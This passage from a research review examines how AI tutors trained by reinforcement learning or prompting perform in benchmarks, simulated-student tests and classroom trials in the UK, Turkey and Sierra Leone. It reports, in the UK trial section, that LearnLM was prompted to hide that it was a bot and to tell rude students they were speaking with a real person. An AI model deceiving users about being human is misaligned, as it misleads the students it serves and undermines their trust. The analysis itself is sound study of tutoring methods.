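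Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same replies from 1 to 5, and the scores changed little on either dataset. The 27B tutor's teaching score rose from 3.67 to 3.74 on MathDial and from 3.27 to 3.31 on Eedi. The improvement was larger over whole dialogues, from 4.20 to 4.50. But the score for correct and suitably worded statements fell from 4.77 to 4.56, despite the gate for correctness. On MathTutorBench, the 27B tutor averaged 0.79 across the tasks on understanding students and teaching them, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.80.

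After training, the 27B model also ended 53% of its dialogues itself, down from 82%, and the rest ran to the turn limit. The reward penalizes long replies but not additional ones. PEARL had a similar problem until Chang and colleagues made every turn reduce the reward.

### How the teaching moves changed

Eduardo's reward doesn't specify any teaching moves, so Macina and colleagues treat the moves that became more common as the tutor's own discoveries. To count them, they used TutorMoments, a benchmark based on real online mathematics lessons for American children in grades 2 to 7. Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe in *When Help is Unhelpful* how experienced teachers marked moments in these lessons where the tutor had an important choice to make. At some of these moments the student needed scaffolding, while at others the student was ready for rigor, the benchmark's term for more demanding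 thinking, such as explaining a correct answer or solving a harder problem alone.

The model being tested reads the lesson up to that moment and then takes over for three turns, with another language model as the student. A judge sorts the tutor's moves into 13 kinds. Macina and colleagues used 100 such moments to compare the 27B model before and after training. They prompted the model only to use what it knows about great tutoring.

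| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming and checking in | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates were designed to produce the drop in explaining and supplying answers. The rise in requests for justification is more interesting, because the tutor could have switched to hints or analogies instead. Macina and colleagues suggest that the mask encouraged these requests, since the student can still use an explanation in their own words during the test.

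In one example, the student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic. Katie's sequence adds 2 each time and Tom's doubles. The trained tutor asks for the key difference between the sequences, and the student explains that Katie's is arithmetic because it adds and Tom's is geometric because it multiplies. The untrained model gives this explanation itself and tells the student to check answer B.

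"Discovery" is probably too strong a word, however. The tutor's training prompt already advised it to let students choose the method and the next step, and said that students remember best what they "put into their own words". This is close to telling the tutor to ask for explanations. Some of the change may therefore come from training turning the prompt's advice into a habit. That would still be useful, because the habit remained when the tutor had only the plain prompt.

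The largest increase was in guiding questions, which Zhang and colleagues define as leading questions that funnel the student toward an answer, rather than in requests for justification. In another example, a student has to continue a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples each time. The trained tutor asks for the second term, then for the rule, and then what to do to 6. The student gives every answer, but the tutor has chosen each step, and neither gate reliably prevents this.

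The tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether, a serious omission because scaffolding is supposed to be temporary. After Julie's problem, a good teacher might give the student the one about fence posts and step back. In Eduardo's training, the lesson covers one problem, and the test follows whether or not the tutor has prepared the student to work alone. Stepping back would help only over several problems, so the training doesn't reward it. A reward that covers a series of problems might bring independent work back, but Macina and colleagues haven't tried one.

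Untrained models share this weakness. According to Ai2's summary of its *TutorMoments* benchmark (2026), human tutors are much more likely than language models to let students work independently. Even with a detailed prompt, the models mostly push students by asking them to explain.

### Training compared with a detailed prompt

TutorMoments also comes with a longer prompt that explains the choice between scaffolding and rigor. It warns that doing the student's thinking is the most common failure in tutoring, and that accepting a quick correct answer can waste a chance to push further. In effect, it gives the model the benchmark's scoring rubric. Macina and colleagues tested their tutor and several larger commercial models with both prompts. Each score is the share of relevant moments the tutor handled well.

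| Tutor | Prompt | Scaffolding | Rigor | Avoids too much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (untrained) | Plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Eduardo-27B | Plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Plain | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (untrained) | Rubric | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Eduardo-27B | Rubric | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Rubric | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
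| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rubric | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, Eduardo was best at scaffolding and at not helping too much, and it came close to Claude on rigor. With the rubric, Claude's rigor score almost doubled, and the commercial models scored clearly higher than Eduardo on rigor and gave too much help less often.

The fairest comparison between training and prompting is within the Qwen model, because everything else stays the same. Training alone raised its rigor score from 0.31 to 0.44, while the rubric alone raised it to 0.60. The rubric also did slightly more to prevent excessive help, and training did slightly more to improve scaffolding. The rubric, a few paragraphs of good instructions, therefore achieved about as much as training at almost no cost, but training was still useful, because using both gave the best result on all three scores.

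Part of the models' improvement in these scores may be specific to this test, because the rubric shows them what the benchmark will reward. Rigor is also hard for a judge to recognize. In Zhang and colleagues' own checks, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 found 90% of the scaffolding that teachers had noted but only 55% of the pushes for rigor. Macina and colleagues used a different judge and a different simulated student, so their numbers can't be combined with those in the benchmark paper, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.62 for scaffolding with the plain prompt. Ai2 also emphasizes that the benchmark measures tutors' behavior rather than students' learning.

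Training has a clearer advantage in speed. With the rubric, Eduardo wrote about 135 tokens of private reasoning per turn, compared with about 770 for Claude and 840 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This is partly because Eduardo's reward penalizes long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the best-scoring models took more than 10 seconds per reply, which is a long wait for a child working on a problem.

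A rubric also works only if someone writes it and the model follows it well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 pushed for rigor at only 53% of the right moments, even with the detailed prompt. Students who open a chatbot at home are unlikely to write a prompt like that. On this evidence, prompting is the better first choice for a school or company that can write good instructions and pay for a leading model. Training makes more sense for a developer who needs quick replies from a smaller open model, though that developer should still write the detailed prompt.

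## Classroom evidence and the limits of simulated students

The gains reported for TutorRL and Eduardo come from language models playing students, and trials with real students are much rarer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reports that only 10 of its 88 studies measured what people learned. Just one met the survey's strict standard for showing that learning lasted or transferred to new material. For models trained to teach, the most detailed classroom evidence comes from Google's trial with Eedi.

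### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Their classes already used Eedi's mathematics platform for an hour a week. The platform sets short units of multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. A student who got a unit's first question wrong received help and then tried the question again.

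Google and Eedi randomly assigned 91 students to written hints, which Eedi had prepared for each wrong option, and 74 students to live tutoring by chat. Whenever a student in the tutoring group needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. In the LearnLM sessions, a human tutor read every draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The same 17 experienced teachers tutored students directly and reviewed LearnLM's drafts.

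This version of LearnLM was fine-tuned from Gemini 2.0 Flash and prompted to tutor in a "clipped, Socratic style" without giving the answer. The prompt also contained the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Other models trained to tutor have had to diagnose the misconception themselves, and have often done so badly.

| What the student did after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | Guessing |
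|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the retry | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Got the next topic's first question right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

Both kinds of tutoring were far better than hints at getting students to correct a mistake. The exact size of this advantage is less certain, because students who canceled a tutoring session got a hint instead and were counted under hints. If impatient students canceled more often, this makes tutoring look somewhat better than it was, but a difference of over 25 points is too large to explain this way.

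The first two rows show little difference between LearnLM and the human tutors, since nearly all students succeeded with either. The third row is more interesting because students answered a question on a new topic without help. Those who had just worked with LearnLM came close to the 69.0% achieved by students who hadn't needed help on the previous topic.

LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on this measure was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. Google and Eedi put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but leaves about one chance in sixteen that the human tutors were at least as good. Before adjustment, the gap was about 17 extra correct answers in 328 attempts. The analysis adjusts for each student's performance before the trial, but it appears to treat repeated sessions with the same student as independent, so the true uncertainty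 is probably larger.

The paper also describes success on the next topic as a sign of durable learning, which is too strong because students answered the question on that topic on the same day as the tutoring. Google and Eedi acknowledge that the design can't measure the effects of working with LearnLM over months, since students kept switching between LearnLM and human tutors.

### What the supervising tutors changed

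LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those with edits of one or two characters, mostly to remove an emoji. The tutors later reviewed only the 926 drafts they had edited or replaced, and found no harmful messages and five factual errors, which the paper reports as 0.1% of all drafts. That figure is a minimum, because the review would have missed any error a tutor had approved during a lesson.

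The most common reason for an edit was the pace of the conversation, which accounted for 44.3% of edits and affected about one draft in nine. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. LearnLM often kept asking questions after the student had run out of patience. One tutor described LearnLM asking more about a correct answer when the child's attitude was "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

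In one such case, LearnLM told a student that the answer was correct and asked the student to explain why. The tutor replaced the request with an explanation that, after subtracting 3, the whole of p − 3 has to be multiplied by 4. Trained tutors are supposed to avoid giving the explanation themselves, but an experienced teacher thought it was the better choice for that student. The prompt may have contributed to the problem, because it allowed LearnLM to question students further after a correct answer in case they were guessing, though it also included an instruction to let students go when they asked.

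Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. Some tutors wanted to greet a student they had already helped twice, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

The tutors also learned from LearnLM. One tutor, who had previously tried to identify each misconception herself, began asking students why they had chosen their answer. If tutors carried such habits into the sessions they taught alone, the trial underestimates LearnLM's advantage.

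### Supervision, training and prompting

The trial tested LearnLM under the supervision of experienced tutors, who rewrote about a quarter of its messages, and had no group in which LearnLM taught alone. Without that supervision, some students would probably have given up during the long questioning that the tutors cut short, while others might have learned more from being pushed. We can't tell from the results which effect would have been larger.

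The trial also did not test fine-tuning against prompting. That would have required another group in which ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the drafts from the same prompt, including its sample Socratic replies and notes on the misconception. A good prompt and a good teacher may have been enough to produce the result. Having two sources of ideas could also help, however the model was trained. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of the strongest studies, found that AI feedback to human tutors can improve both their teaching and their students' results. *Research on AI Tutoring*, a guide for school leaders from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, accordingly recommends AI that supports tutors over AI that replaces them.

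Students may also have behaved differently because the tutor seemed human. They knew tutors might use AI support, but the chat looked the same in both kinds of session, and LearnLM was prompted not to reveal that it was a bot. The prompt included a sample reply telling rude students that they were speaking to a real person. Learners tend to be less patient with questions from a machine, so LearnLM might have had more difficulty tutoring them if it had been openly identified as an AI.

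A field experiment in a Turkish high school shows how much a prompt alone can matter. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand students one of three kinds of support while they practiced mathematics. One group used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, another used GPT-4 with a prompt containing teachers' hints and an instruction not to give the answer, and the third had only the usual books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

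| Support during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 prompted to give hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot helped students finish their exercises but left them worse prepared for the exam. The hint prompt largely removed this harm without changing the model's weights, so a school doesn't need a specially trained model to avoid most of it. But the prompted tutor didn't improve exam scores, even though practice scores more than doubled. Students' success while help is available is therefore a poor measure of what they have learned, and TutorRL's reward has the same weakness.

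This trial and the one in the UK tested different things, so their results don't conflict. The Turkish students used the chatbots without a tutor checking each message, and their exam measured what they could do alone. The UK trial compared a supervised model with expert human tutors by how students did on a question soon after getting help. Fesler and colleagues found the Turkish pattern more widely: students make clear gains while they have AI, but results are mixed once they work without it. They also found more promise in tools that guide students through the steps than in general chatbots.

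### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

The largest trial so far of a model with teaching-specific training took place in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports on the trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

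Students worked with Gemini in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer. Their teacher set the goals, prepared opening questions, led a discussion afterward and summed up. Teachers in both groups received the same training. Another organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Classes with Guided Learning scored 0.258 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), about the difference between the 50th and 60th percentiles. This is a useful gain for such a short program, though the interval includes effects too small to matter. Google equates the result with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning by comparing it with typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large mainly because students in many of those countries make little measurable progress in a year.

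Dropout is unlikely to explain the result. The AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers had recorded their plans in advance, reports 1,637 students at the final test and no link between dropping out and using Gemini. But the researchers finished collecting data within a week of the last lessons, so the trial did not measure whether the gains lasted.

Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student started above the average. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. This is worrying, because students who start behind need tutoring most. The researchers suspect that motivation, reading and experience with computers limited the weaker students. Guiding questions may also work poorly for students who lack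 the knowledge to answer them.

The trial supports using Guided Learning in well-organized lessons but provides little evidence about the value of fine-tuning. The feature combines LearnLM's training with detailed system instructions, according to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*. The classes also received devices, partner work and a new lesson structure, any of which could have helped. Google says in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that better prompting alone wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool. That may be true, but neither trial tested it.

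Only 5.0% of the conversations, by volume, were mainly attempts to get direct answers, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages. But these students sat beside a partner, with a teacher in the room, and the exercise did not affect their grades. Students doing homework alone have different incentives. Rojas reports that a Google pilot will extend Guided Learning beyond the classroom product and into Google Search for selected US schools.

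### Other evidence from 2026

The number of papers with strong causal evidence about AI in education is growing quickly. Fesler and colleagues found 20 in a review published in March 2026, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) counted 52 in the November update. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, where the earlier review had found none.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for 2,383 people practicing questions from the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. AI tutoring produced gains statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors. One AI tutor achieved this at a cost of less than a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. The result is about AI tutors in general, so it can't be attributed to training models to tutor.

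In the quantitative sessions, faster replies were associated with more student messages, more correct practice and larger gains. This is only a correlation, but it makes Eduardo's shorter reasoning look more valuable. Speed could also have contributed to LearnLM's results in the UK, where tutors said the drafts made it easier to help several students at once.

Other results are less encouraging. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes two studies involving the same researcher. One found hints that a little mathematics practice with an AI tutor might help struggling middle schoolers. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. Even a well-trained tutor can only teach students who use it, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* also cites a study of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which long-term access didn't automatically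 lead students to have substantial tutoring conversations.

Reinforcement learning has produced one promising result with real students, but it was used to choose practice problems, not to train a tutor's replies. The same survey describes a five-month trial in high schools by Chung and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Turkish study. They used reinforcement learning to choose which problem a student should practice next, alongside a language-model tutor. The training signal came from how students interacted with the system. On a final exam taken without AI, these students did better than those who received the problems in a fixed order. The result suggests that choosing problems may be at least as promising a use of reinforcement learning as training a tutor's replies.

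The papers that introduced SocraticLM, TutorRL, PEARL, PedagogicalRL-Thinking and Eduardo report no trial of student learning. The strength of their evidence depends on how well simulated students, judges or both substitute for a trial with real students.

### How realistic are simulated students?

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* tests this directly with conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi. The researchers gave a model a real conversation up to the student's next turn, had it write that turn, and compared the result with what the student had actually written. One of the simulated students was GPT-4.1 with a lightly adapted version of the prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for TutorRL's student.

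The table shows how often the simulated turn matched the real student's turn in the kind of move (such as answering, asking for information or just acknowledging), in whether the answer was correct, and in the error made. The last column covers only turns where the real student made a mistake.

| Simulated student | Same kind of move | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompt adapted from TutorRL | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
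| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the real student's behavior | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real students | 67% | 57% | 6.6% |
| The same model after DPO | 68% | 58% | 5.3% |

The prompted students matched real students' correctness slightly better than the fine-tuned ones did, but mostly because they usually answered correctly and real students were right more than half the time. When a real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with the TutorRL-style prompt made the same one about once in 45 attempts. Even a summary that revealed how the student had behaved raised this only to about one in five. Three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics checked a sample of the turns and found a similar pattern.

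Models prompted to act as students also write too well. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that thanked the tutor and named the option. Real students averaged about four words per turn. Fine-tuning brought the style much closer to that of real students but made the simulated students too similar to each other, whereas some real students are talkative and others sound helpless throughout.

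These scores come from a harsh test. Nobody can predict exactly what a 12-year-old will type next, and the researchers don't know how high a perfect simulation would score. A simulated student could also be useful for training without copying any particular child, as long as it makes the kinds of mistakes children make. But the low scores for errors still matter, because trained tutors have been weakest at finding and correcting misconceptions, and they have little chance to improve if they rarely encounter realistic mistakes in training.

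Macina and colleagues try to avoid this problem by not assigning their student model a persona. Llama answers as well as it can, so its errors are real. This is better than using a model that can solve Julie's problem but is told to act as if it can't, since such a student may reach the right answer whatever the tutor does. But an 8-billion-parameter model fails for different reasons than a child does. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that it has no human working memory, emotions or childhood misconceptions, and that a tutor may adapt to the failings of the one student it trains with.

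Simulated students also differ from real ones in patience, and the UK trial suggests that this matters. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains simulated students on the records of individual learners, cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive and emotionally flat. Such a student will answer a tenth guiding question as willingly as the first. Eduardo's tutor learned to ask for justification more often, but human tutors in the UK sometimes deleted such requests because the student had had enough. The tutors may sometimes have been wrong, but a model can't learn when to stop asking from a reward based on a student who never loses patience.

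Simulated students in training are also usually cooperative. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier tests of answer leakage typically assumed well-meaning students, so low leak rates may not hold for students determined to get the answer.

For reinforcement learning, it matters most that a simulated student responds to good and bad teaching as a real one would. If clear guidance helps real students more than a confusing question does, it should also help the simulated student more, and by a similar amount. Measuring how well the simulator predicts a real student's next message doesn't test this, because the real student received only one version of the tutor's reply. *StudentSim* measures whether its simulated students reach the right answer under guidance, but notes that only controlled studies with real students could show whether they would do the same.

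### Similar gains from very different tutors

Eduardo's results suggest that at least one simulated student fails this test. In Macina and colleagues' comparison, every competent tutor raised the student's normalized gain on the new problem by 0.19 to 0.29, although the tutors differed greatly in how often they gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
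| Eduardo-27B | 0.29 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% |
| Eduardo-14B | 0.21 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.14 | 93% |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.13 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (untrained) | 0.10 | 17% (unreliable) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Eduardo-14B produced the same gain, but Eduardo-14B gave away the solution about six times as often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it away in nearly every conversation and still achieved two-thirds of Gemini's gain. The test hides the tutor's messages but not the student's, so some of that gain may come from solutions the student had copied into its own messages. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts during the conversation.

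The last row supports this explanation. Most of the untrained 4B model's turns reached the student empty, yet the student still gained 0.10, almost half of what it gained with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The turns that contained text may explain some of this, but a mostly silent tutor shouldn't get so close to a leading model if the test mainly measures teaching. Running the same test with a partner that only says "go on" would show how much of the gain requires a tutor.

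Macina and colleagues therefore call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors, and base their claims about quality on other benchmarks. This is sensible, but those benchmarks mostly measure whether a tutor's replies look like good teaching. A trial could have real students learn from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Eduardo-14B, then test them on new problems a few weeks later. If students learned equally well from both, leak rates would matter less than most researchers in this area assume. If they learned more from Gemini, the simulated gain would have failed to capture a difference that matters for real students.

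## What tutor training costs in problem-solving accuracy and general helpfulness

Training a model to tutor could make it worse at solving problems, which a tutor still needs to do, or make it withhold answers from users who have good reasons to want them. Researchers have measured the first effect in several ways, though mostly in mathematics, and have barely measured the second.

### Accuracy before and after training

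Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training methods. They tested trained tutors on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), and MATH500 (500 harder math problems). The table gives each score, with the change from the tutor's own base model in brackets.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 77.9% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
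| SFT | 79.3% (+1.4) | 79.5% (−7.3) | 66.0% (−9.4) |
| Multi-turn DPO | 78.0% (+0.1) | 87.0% (+0.2) | 76.4% (+1.0) |
| TutorRL with λ = 1.0 (hard reward) | 77.3% (−0.6) | 86.1% (−0.7) | 73.6% (−1.8) |
| The same, with planning | 77.1% (−0.8) | 85.3% (−1.5) | 76.8% (+1.4) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (base) | 67.2% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| SocraticLM (Qwen version) | 65.1% (−2.1) | 84.4% (−4.9) | 80.4% (−0.8) |

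On MATH500, the SFT tutor solved 47 fewer problems than its base model, and the TutorRL tutor solved nine fewer. A drop of nine problems out of 500 could easily be chance, but a drop of 47 could not. SFT clearly reduced this model's math accuracy, while reinforcement learning with the hard reward reduced it little or not at all.

Multi-turn DPO didn't reduce accuracy, so reinforcement learning isn't the only method that can preserve it. But the DPO tutor leaked slightly more answers than the untrained model, and its accuracy may have held because training hardly changed the tutor.

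SocraticLM started from a different model and learned from different data, so its row doesn't fairly compare its method with the others. It lost the most accuracy on GSM8K, which supplied many of the problems in the original SocraticLM dialogues. Even after its losses, it solved more of MATH500 than TutorRL did (80.4% against 73.6%), because its base model specializes in mathematics. The choice of base model can therefore matter more than the loss from training, though this base model did much worse on MMLU.

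### The claim of no degradation

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' results on MathTutorBench don't fully support their conclusion that teaching a model to tutor "does not come at the cost of reasoning ability". The next table shows three of the benchmark's tasks: solving word problems, judging whether a student's solution is correct, and writing the teacher's next turn.

| Tutor | Problems solved | Judging solutions (F1) | Win rate over human teachers |
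|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| SFT | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

With λ at 0.75, TutorRL's accuracy fell by eight points, almost as much as with SFT. That drop is too large to be chance on any test with more than a few hundred problems. The result is awkward because the paper singles out this setting as a good balance between helping the student and withholding the answer.

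The two tables are consistent because they cover different versions of TutorRL, only some of which kept their accuracy. The first table covers only the hard version, which gives every rejected conversation the same negative reward, and the second covers only versions with the ordinary penalty.

The version with no penalty, which was free to give answers, lost only one point after the same kind of training with the same student. This suggests that learning to withhold answers did the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the harm doesn't simply grow with the penalty, since the version with a penalty of 1.25 lost less than the one at 0.75. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference between those two may be due to luck.

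The DPO tutor's scores are almost identical to the base model's on all three tasks, which supports the suspicion that it barely changed.

SFT most harmed the model's ability to judge students' solutions, lowering its score from 0.63 to 0.27. All three TutorRL versions kept this ability, which a tutor arguably needs more than it needs to solve problems quickly. SFT slightly improved two related skills, finding the student's first mistake (0.39 to 0.45) and reaching the right answer despite a wrong one in the conversation (0.04 to 0.10). Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues take this as a reason to combine SFT and RL in future.

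### Lost ability or a new habit

A model can score lower on these tests without having forgotten any mathematics. If a tutor replies to the problem about Julie's book by asking how many pages she read today, the reply counts as wrong, even if the tutor could have worked out the answer, 42. A developer can probably fix this habit of answering with questions by changing the prompt. Lost ability is more serious because the tutor would also make mistakes while teaching.

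Counting how many failed replies contain a wrong answer and how many contain no answer could show whether SFT reduced the model's ability or changed its habits, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't report this. Their test settings provide weak evidence that SFT mainly changed its habits. The prompt included five examples for MMLU, four for GSM8K and none for MATH500, and SFT's results got worse in that order. Changed habits would explain this, because examples show the model what kind of reply the test requires. But MATH500 is also the hardest mathematics in the set, and a real loss of ability could produce the same order.

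### Why imitation may disturb more

The usual explanation starts with how each method changes the model. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, and it turns these scores into probabilities. When SFT trains on a token to which the model gives probability p, it pushes that token's raw score up in proportion to

1 − p.

The push is 0.1 for a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, but 0.99 for one to which it gives a probability of only 0.01. Most of the change therefore comes from wording the model would not have used. The model uses the same weights to solve equations and answer history questions, so a strong push can affect those abilities too.

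Reinforcement learning trains on what the model has just written. It will write a token with probability 0.01 only about once in a hundred times, so the average push toward that token is roughly

0.01 × 0.99 × A,

where A is the advantage of the conversations that contain it. That is about a hundredth of the push under SFT if A is 1. Training mostly shifts the balance among replies the model already gives, and GRPO's clipping limits each shift further.

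The reward may also protect accuracy. TutorRL and Eduardo don't give the tutor the answer, so a tutor that can no longer solve the problems will confuse the student and receive a lower reward. SFT lacks this check because it trains the tutor to match the example, even if the tutor could not have found the solution itself. SocraticLM also had the solution in its prompt.

These explanations are plausible, but the tutoring experiments don't establish them. The SFT examples came from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' own tutoring simulations, so the base model may have written much of the text it was trained to imitate. If so, unfamiliar wording can't be the main cause of the loss. Multi-turn DPO also used a fixed set of conversations and lost no accuracy, while TutorRL with λ at 0.75 learned from its own conversations and lost eight points. A better test would train one tutor by imitation and another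 on its own output until their teaching differed equally from the base model's, then compare their accuracy.

The broader claim, that imitation often reduces accuracy, has more support. SocraticLM's accuracy on GSM8K halved when its training included no solved problems, and PEARL's judge found more errors in the model's explanations after the fine-tuning stage. *EduAlign* (2025), which trained models for several kinds of educational task, found a much smaller effect. In its 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the score for basic factual accuracy from 9.22 to 9.11, while GRPO raised it to 9.30. In its 32-billion-parameter model, both methods lowered the score slightly, so reinforcement learning no longer had an advantage.

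### Eduardo's accuracy

Macina and colleagues report that Eduardo-27B solved MathTutorBench problems as accurately as its base model did. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how correct and suitably worded each tutor's statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows these ratings before and after training, for whole dialogues and for single replies in two sets of human tutoring conversations.

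| Model | Whole dialogues | MathDial replies | Eedi replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.88 → 4.19 | 2.90 → 3.79 | 3.27 → 4.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.20 → 4.27 | 3.17 → 3.90 | 3.70 → 4.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.45 → 3.59 | 3.84 → 3.69 | 4.34 → 4.28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.77 → 4.56 | 4.12 → 4.15 | 4.50 → 4.45 |

The large gains of the two smallest models are partly misleading, because many of their replies reached the student empty before training. For the other two models, the changes are small and go in both directions. The 27B model's drop of 0.21 in whole dialogues is the most worth checking. Its private reasoning in these dialogues fell from 427 tokens per turn to 57, so it may have checked its work less. But the rating also covers wording, and the model may have lost points for using language at the wrong level.

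Eduardo's correctness gate should discourage mathematical mistakes directly. When Macina and colleagues removed both gates from the 4B model's training, its rating in whole dialogues fell from 4.19 to 3.43. The rating was lower still, at 3.30, when they kept the gates but tested the student on the original problem. The gate therefore can't explain all of the full method's accuracy.

### A reasoning model that lost much more

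Shim and Lee (2026) report far larger losses from reinforcement learning for tutoring in *The Tutoring Effectiveness Index*. After training with GRPO, the model's private reasoning shrank from 1,764 words per turn to 119. Relative to its level before training, the model's accuracy fell by 71% on subject knowledge and 80% on knowledge of teaching.

Whatever the starting scores were, these drops leave at most 29% accuracy on the first test and 20% on the second. If the questions had four options, as such tests often do, guessing would score 25%. A model that does no better than guessing has probably stopped answering the questions properly, and may have retained much of its knowledge.

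Shim and Lee's training also made the model a worse tutor. Before training, talking to it raised the simulated student's solve rate by 18 points, but afterward it lowered the rate by about one point. PedagogicalRL-Thinking also trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with GRPO, and its tutors still raised the solve rate by 27 to 29 points. Shim and Lee's result therefore looks more like a failed training run than a normal effect of tutor training. It is still good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically preserve a model's abilities, especially if the model depends on long reasoning.

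Shim and Lee propose a method in which a model without tutor training writes several candidate replies and one is selected using four simple signals, such as whether the reply ends with a question and how dense its mathematical steps are. With eight candidates, the improvement rate in scenarios where the student started with a wrong answer rose from 59.0% to 81.9%. The model keeps its existing abilities because its weights don't change, but it has to generate eight replies for each one it sends.

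### What reviewers and learners preferred

Helpfulness is harder to measure than accuracy because users want different things at different times. A student practicing for a test may benefit from being asked how many pages Julie read today, even if the student doesn't want the question. The student's parent, who is only checking the finished homework, needs the answer, 42.

The evaluation in *LearnLM* shows a gap between being taught well and feeling helped. Reviewers preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13% on average, but the experts who had played the learners showed no substantial preference. Reviewers also clearly preferred LearnLM to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while those experts did not. Both groups preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o.

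Both groups judged the same conversations, and Google required an advanced degree and at least two years of tutoring experience in each, so expertise doesn't explain the difference. But about three reviewers rated each pair, while only one person had played the learner, so the reviewers' average is more precise and could detect a smaller preference. The reviewers also answered many questions about each tutor's teaching before comparing the two, which probably drew their attention to what LearnLM's training had targeted.

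The learners' written explanations suggest what they cared about. The LearnLM team took a sample of these explanations from comparisons with all three rival models and sorted them by theme.

| Theme | When they preferred LearnLM (94 explanations) | When they preferred the other model (80 explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging the learner | 33% | 16% |
| Giving away answers | 34% | 19% |
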